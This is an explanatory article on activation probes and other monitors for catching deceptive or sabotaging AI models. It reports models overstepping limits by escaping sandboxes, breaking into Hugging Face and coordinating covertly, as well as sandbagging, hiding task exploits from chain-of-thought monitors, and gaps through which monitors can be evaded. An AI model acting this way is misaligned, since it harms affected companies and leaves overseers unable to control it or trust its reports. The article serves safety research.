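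People are the scarcest part of the system. The highest-priority alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, and some critical ones can pause the work automatically. But according to Diario TI, OpenAI can't page staff around the clock for every alert because of false alarms. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. Alerts from most other traffic reach staff during working hours, and paging is switched off for internal Codex use. OpenAI is working on a rule that would pause an agent if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. This would make late responses less dangerous, but every unanswered false alarm would stop legitimate work.

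Outside the company, a version of the system covers tool use by models above OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber capability. Where the product allows, it pauses the conversation and shows the user what it found. Business customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams, but the system doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's reviewers. In the API, which other software uses to access the models, it covers requests with tools in only one of OpenAI's two main formats. The monitor may also have less context for customers whose data OpenAI has promised not to keep.

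### The Hugging Face replay and the September alert

OpenAI cites two incidents as evidence that the system works. The first began in July 2026, during internal tests of its models' hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes it mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI, the agents coordinated through an improvised message board inside a tool for storing software packages.

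OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors running. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Responders would have had ample time to stop the attack if they had understood the alert and acted on it.

The replay is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than those timings suggest. OpenAI strengthened the monitors after the incident, so it knew what they would have to catch. Nobody outside the company has published a validation of the replay, and a recording of one attack can't show how many false alarms the same settings would raise on ordinary work. The original tests had no misalignment monitors switched on, so some of the improvement comes from covering more of the company's work, and a simpler monitor might also have raised the alarm in time.

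The second incident happened during live training in September, so it avoids the problem of hindsight. A model exploited a fault in how DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, was configured and reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened containment. The alert came early enough for people to intervene during the run, but after the model had reached the internet.

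Neither incident is clear evidence for activation probes, because the accounts in NDTV Profit, Diario TI and Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* give the timings but don't identify the layer that raised either alert.

It is especially unclear what raised the alert in the September case. In August, The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that new monitoring with activation classifiers was mandatory for OpenAI's most capable training runs. SecurityWeek described classifiers that inspected the model's activity at every token it generated and escalated anomalies. But in NDTV Profit's account of the October system, frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go directly to the reviewing model. The September run took place between the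 August report and the October account. If OpenAI had already stopped using probes on this traffic, the reviewing model probably raised the alert. Otherwise, a probe may have done so.

NDTV Profit attributes the exemption to the sensitivity of the probes. This may mean that probes tuned to catch almost everything would flag so much of this unusual traffic that screening it first would save little. When traffic skips the probes, the reviewing model checks the agent at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would matter for an agent that works for hours within one turn. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested an earlier version of the monitoring and found that some activity could escape review.

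The probes may have played a part in the July replay, because that incident took place in evaluations, which NDTV Profit doesn't list among the exemptions. But the system's later layers would have had to examine the case before anyone received an alert, so the 30-minute figure describes the whole system.

The reported overhead doesn't show the probes' contribution either. The Next Web reports that the August monitoring had an overhead of roughly 20% of compute. A linear probe adds almost no compute to running a model, and Gao found that capturing one layer's activations slowed his small model by at most 0.07%. Most of the 20% must therefore come from something other than the probes' arithmetic, perhaps the later stages or the engineering needed to collect activations at that scale.

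OpenAI tests the monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but its October account gives no detection rates. OpenAI reports that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on the smaller Terra and Luna, and acknowledges that it had optimised the monitoring prompt for Sol. To assess the probes, outsiders would need to know how many harmful sessions they flagged, how many they missed that were found in the random sample, and how many harmless sessions they sent to the reviewer.

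## Using probes when the model may be working against its overseers

AI control is the design of safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. A developer can take this precaution without believing that any current model has such aims, just as a bank can require a second signature on large payments even when it trusts its staff.

A developer can judge a misuse probe by its average recall on a representative collection of attacks, but that average doesn't guarantee any minimum recall when the model is working against its overseers. Such a model may try to look harmless, so its harmful actions may not resemble the attacks in the collection. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful actions in a test, and every miss involves the same kind of action. If a model took only that kind of action, the monitor would catch nothing.

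### Where a probe could fit

Hollinsworth and colleagues describe a monitor as a trusted system that flags certain behaviour in another, usually more powerful, model. The trusted system may be a weaker language model that the developer has more reason to trust, or a person. Neither can examine every action closely, so a probe could score them all, and those scores could be used to select which ones the weaker model or person reads.

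Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and reviewers can read 1,000 of them. If they choose at random, they have a 1% chance of reading any particular harmful action. If they read the 1,000 actions that a probe scores highest, and 80% of harmful actions are in that group, the chance rises to 80%. As in any cascade, the probe's misses matter more than its false alarms, because reviewers see a low-scoring action only if a random check picks it, as in OpenAI's review of unflagged traffic.

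### Monitoring without relying on what the model writes

The main argument for using a probe here is that, unlike a chain-of-thought monitor, it doesn't depend on what the model writes. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called chain-of-thought monitoring promising but warned that it might be fragile. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor", but gave a similar warning about the future.

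Astra's system card reports a substantial decline in how well its chain of thought can be monitored. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor, answering questions about what another model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. When the monitor saw only the chain of thought, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing, so the evidence was missing. The gap mostly closed when Astra reasoned at greater length, but it remained in a test of destructive actions.

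A monitor given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding a violation in one test. A monitor given everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

OpenAI also measured "controllability", a model's ability to follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as writing it only in lowercase. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to do so to mislead a monitor, though the test doesn't show that Astra does this.

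Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute which suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth", a design that runs the same layers repeatedly, so part of the reasoning never appears in words. Some AI safety experts worry that this makes models harder to control. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architecture did not cause the rise in controllability, but this does not establish whether the architecture helps Astra do more without written reasoning.

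These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, and the company reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Still, it expects that similar declines in future models would soon make it much less confident in its current monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways to audit models beyond reading their chain of thought. The system card lists activation monitoring as one alternative under investigation.

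A probe could help most when the model's actions are ambiguous. If a model does badly on a safety research task, a monitor that sees only its actions can't easily distinguish a lack of ability from deliberately holding back. The model's activations might differ between these two cases, even if the code it wrote were the same.

### A classifier with no aims of its own

A language model used as a monitor may share the faults of the model it watches, especially if the same developer trained both in similar ways. In the worst case, it could have aims of its own and let harmful actions pass. A probe can make systematic mistakes, but it is too simple to have aims, plan, or recognise that someone is testing it. For Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, the linear probe from Hollinsworth and colleagues has about 25,000 parameters. Their largest, the axial probe, has 7.3 million,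 about one for every 54,000 in the model.

One of their experiments shows why a shared fault matters. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, so a monitor built from such a model may accept the same false statements. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, which doesn't share the censorship, label answers to 90 of these questions. The probes separated the most deceptive answers from the fully truthful ones with an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. But the researchers left out the answers in between, which made the task easier.

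### Why real examples of scheming are so scarce

A probe needs labelled examples, and the most important ones here are of strategic deception, in which a model systematically tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples of it that they can label with confidence.

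In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that simple probes could catch models with planted backdoors, which behaved badly only when a trigger appeared in the input. Smith and colleagues ask whether such a model is deceiving anyone or only carrying out a conditioned reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A probe that detects the first kind of deception may not detect the second. To tell the two apart in a model, researchers have to change what its listener knows and see whether its behaviour changes too.

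Researchers often get around the shortage of examples of lying by telling a model to lie or placing it in a story where lying makes sense. A probe trained on these examples may learn to detect acting rather than lying. Tyagi and Heimersheim used the MASK benchmark for their honesty probes. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing fiction, describing the agent's posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

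A prompt can also change what the model believes, and then a false answer isn't a lie. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they had great difficulty getting it to admit otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed its belief about its identity.

Developers can't rely on natural examples of misbehaviour appearing in tests, because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo therefore considers the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence about Astra's alignment.

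One reply is to look for statements the model believes are false instead of deceptive intent. Examples of these are easier to produce, and a model that is deceiving its overseers will often need to make such a statement, at least when questioned. But researchers still have to establish what the model believes, and this approach misses deception that uses true but misleading statements. Another reply is that probes trained on simple lies may generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept that this could happen, but they object that nobody can currently test it, so a probe's evidence alone would give a developer little basis for a costly decision such as withdrawing a model.

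### From instructed lies to trained ones

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) set the pattern for later deception probes. They trained linear probes on pairs of texts that differed in whether the instructions called for honesty or deception. According to *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), the study reported a recall of at least 96% at a 1% false positive rate.

Cooney and his colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled from all the harmless responses, even though the probe scored each response by averaging over its tokens. A threshold that 1% of tokens exceed isn't generally exceeded by 1% of responses. After they corrected the mismatch, recall fell to 73.2%.

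The wording of the instructions used to produce a probe's training examples can also matter more than the probe's design. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 linear probes and attributed 70.6% of the variation in performance to these instructions, which were given as system prompts, and less to the choice of layer, training data or aggregation rule. The best single probe improved AUROC by 0.032 over the baseline, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. The 0.108 gain is an upper bound, because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results.

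Cooney and colleagues tested whether probes for instructed lies also detect lies that a model has learned to tell in training. For instructed lies, they gave 31 open models trivia questions that each model could answer correctly, along with one of 64 prompts encouraging lying or one of 64 encouraging honesty. Detection was generally better in more capable models.

For trained lies, the researchers built 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. One acts as if the user is female. It translates "I went to the bakery" into French using the feminine form, then denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another does badly on maths questions in English but not in other languages.

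The table compares the detectors on instructed and trained lies. Its balanced accuracy figures are medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches (recall) and the share of honest answers it passes, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The "Did-You-Lie" probe reads the activation at the model's answer to a question about whether it has just lied. The last detector asks the model 50 unrelated questions and uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in its answers instead of activations.

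| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, instructed | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe based on Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers set thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary harmless responses. If that rate held in the test, the first probe, with a balanced accuracy of 0.52, caught only about 5% of trained lies, and the second, with 0.65, caught about 31%. Both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so their scores still carried some information about which responses were lies, but at these thresholds they missed most of them.

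The Did-You-Lie probe did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, when the researchers used instructions instead of training to give the model the hidden gender belief. This suggests that the training caused the probe's decline. The first probe did poorly in both cases, so it seems not to generalise to this kind of lie.

A language model that read the chain of thought did best on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it, because the researchers kept only the cases where the written reasoning revealed the hidden belief. They did this because labelling a statement as a lie requires some way to detect the belief behind it. For the same reason, researchers can test probes only on lies that some other method can find.

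Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. They think weaker signals could still be useful alongside other methods of finding faults. Using a probe to select actions for review is closer to this second use.

### Larger probes and hidden sabotage

Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. They built a dataset of 163,016 labelled conversations, most adapted from existing datasets, and trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. The false statements in the dataset contradict either something earlier in the text or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without knowing what the model believed. They then tested whether the probes could detect sabotage by agents.

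Each agent had an ordinary task, and some were also told to complete a hidden task that the user hadn't requested. After each tool call, the system used the yes-or-no contrast described earlier, with a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks. The best monitors that read only the text of the agents' actions reached 0.977 and 0.976.

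The gap was larger at a strict threshold. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent and a 1% false positive rate, one probe's detection rate on steps after sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes kept improving with more training data, with no sign of levelling off.

These results are the best evidence so far that a probe can compete with a language-model monitor on sabotage, but they depend on the conditions of the test:

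- The text monitors couldn't read the agents' reasoning. The researchers excluded it deliberately, because future models may not reason in a form that people can monitor.
- Monitors based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did poorly because their providers blocked some of the requests, so the comparison doesn't show how well those models could judge the actions.
- The researchers set each threshold using the harmless steps in the test itself. A threshold set in advance might produce more false alarms, which they acknowledge could be a problem in deployment.
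- The agents were following instructions to sabotage. An agent that decided to do so without instructions might have different activations.

The objection about acting also applies to the last condition. The probes weren't trained on these sabotage tasks, so they can't have succeeded just by memorising them. But an agent with a secret instruction may still represent that it is following one, and a probe could respond to that.

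The text monitors' high scores also show that the agents' misbehavior was usually visible in their actions. A probe adds little in such cases. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reviews several studies in which access to a model's internals helped less than researchers had hoped when the transcript already contained the answer. It describes the black-to-white boost, which is how much a text monitor improves when it is also given the probe's scores. A developer considering a probe for control needs this figure more than the probe's standalone accuracy.

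### When the visible text gives nothing away

To test cases where text monitors can't succeed, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight model organisms with hidden goals, seven of them built by Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth's group asked each model whether it had a particular goal. A model gives the same denial whether or not it has the goal, so a lie can be identified only from the model's internals.

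The probes' AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 for the two with hidden beliefs about the user's gender, and only 0.63 for the model that deliberately did badly at maths. The researchers argue that this last model may not believe it has the goal unless reminded. When they included an example of the hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. The initial failure still matters because deliberate underperformance is one of the problems for which OpenAI most needs evidence beyond a model's actions.

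A much simpler method did about as well on these denials. The researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, compared with 0.908 for the axial probe. The probes were better at detecting sabotage, so the advantage of reading activations varies with the task.

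### Relying on a signal from the untrusted model

Even if a probe has no aims of its own, it gets all its information from the activations of an untrusted model that may have aims, and training shapes those activations. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe can work only if deception leaves some consistent trace. They compare deception to a kind of attack that a chess program often finds by searching through moves, even though no component of the program represents it. A model's deceptive behaviour could similarly have no single internal cause.

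In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction in the activations that distinguished deceptive responses, removed it and looked for another. They found about 20 such directions in a model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in some larger ones. A probe could therefore use many different directions to detect deception in these models, but a probe that learned only one might miss a kind of deception represented along another.

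A model may also have a hidden goal in some situations and not in others. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to recommend a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, to business customers and deny doing so. It behaved normally for users of the free service. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of the model's lies to business customers and flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users.

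The researchers suggest that the model may not believe it has the goal when talking to a free user. The probe would then be right not to flag the denial, but a developer who tested only that situation would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. This limitation is serious for testing before release but less so for live monitoring, because a probe that runs on every exchange will also run when the goal is active.

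A truth probe that does worse than chance on deceptive answers may have learned to detect the expected answer instead of the true one, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). If all the training examples come from tasks that call for the truth, the true answer is always also the expected answer, and the probe may have learned either. On tasks that call for a false answer, the two are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the expected answer. Researchers sometimes conclude from such a result that the model has learned to hide what it knows, but the result is not evidence of that.

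A probe can be useful for control even if the untrusted model can influence its own activations. The model also produces the chain of thought and actions that other monitors read, and a probe helps if it fails in different cases from those monitors. It is unknown whether their failures would still differ if the model were actively trying to look harmless.

### Keeping the probe out of training

If a developer penalises a model during training whenever a deception probe raises an alarm, the model might become more honest, or it might only stop setting off the probe. The alarms would disappear in both cases, so the developer could no longer use them to tell which had happened. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of research on deception, cites early evidence of the second outcome with chain-of-thought monitors, where models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks but hid this in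 their reasoning.

The usual proposal is to keep the probe out of training and use it only to observe. This removes the direct pressure on the model to evade the probe, but a developer can still apply that pressure by accident when choosing which model to release. Suppose a company trains ten versions of a model and releases the one that sets off the fewest alarms. This favours versions that behave well, but also versions whose bad behaviour the probe can't detect. A second probe that plays no part in training or choosing the model would provide a partial check, as long as the two probes don't miss the same bad behaviour.

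In tests, researchers have made probes miss cases. Cooney and colleagues didn't train any of their models to defeat the detectors, but they call for contests in which one team trains a model to do this and another tries to catch its lies. Results from models without such training may overstate how well a detector would work against a model that was trying to avoid it.
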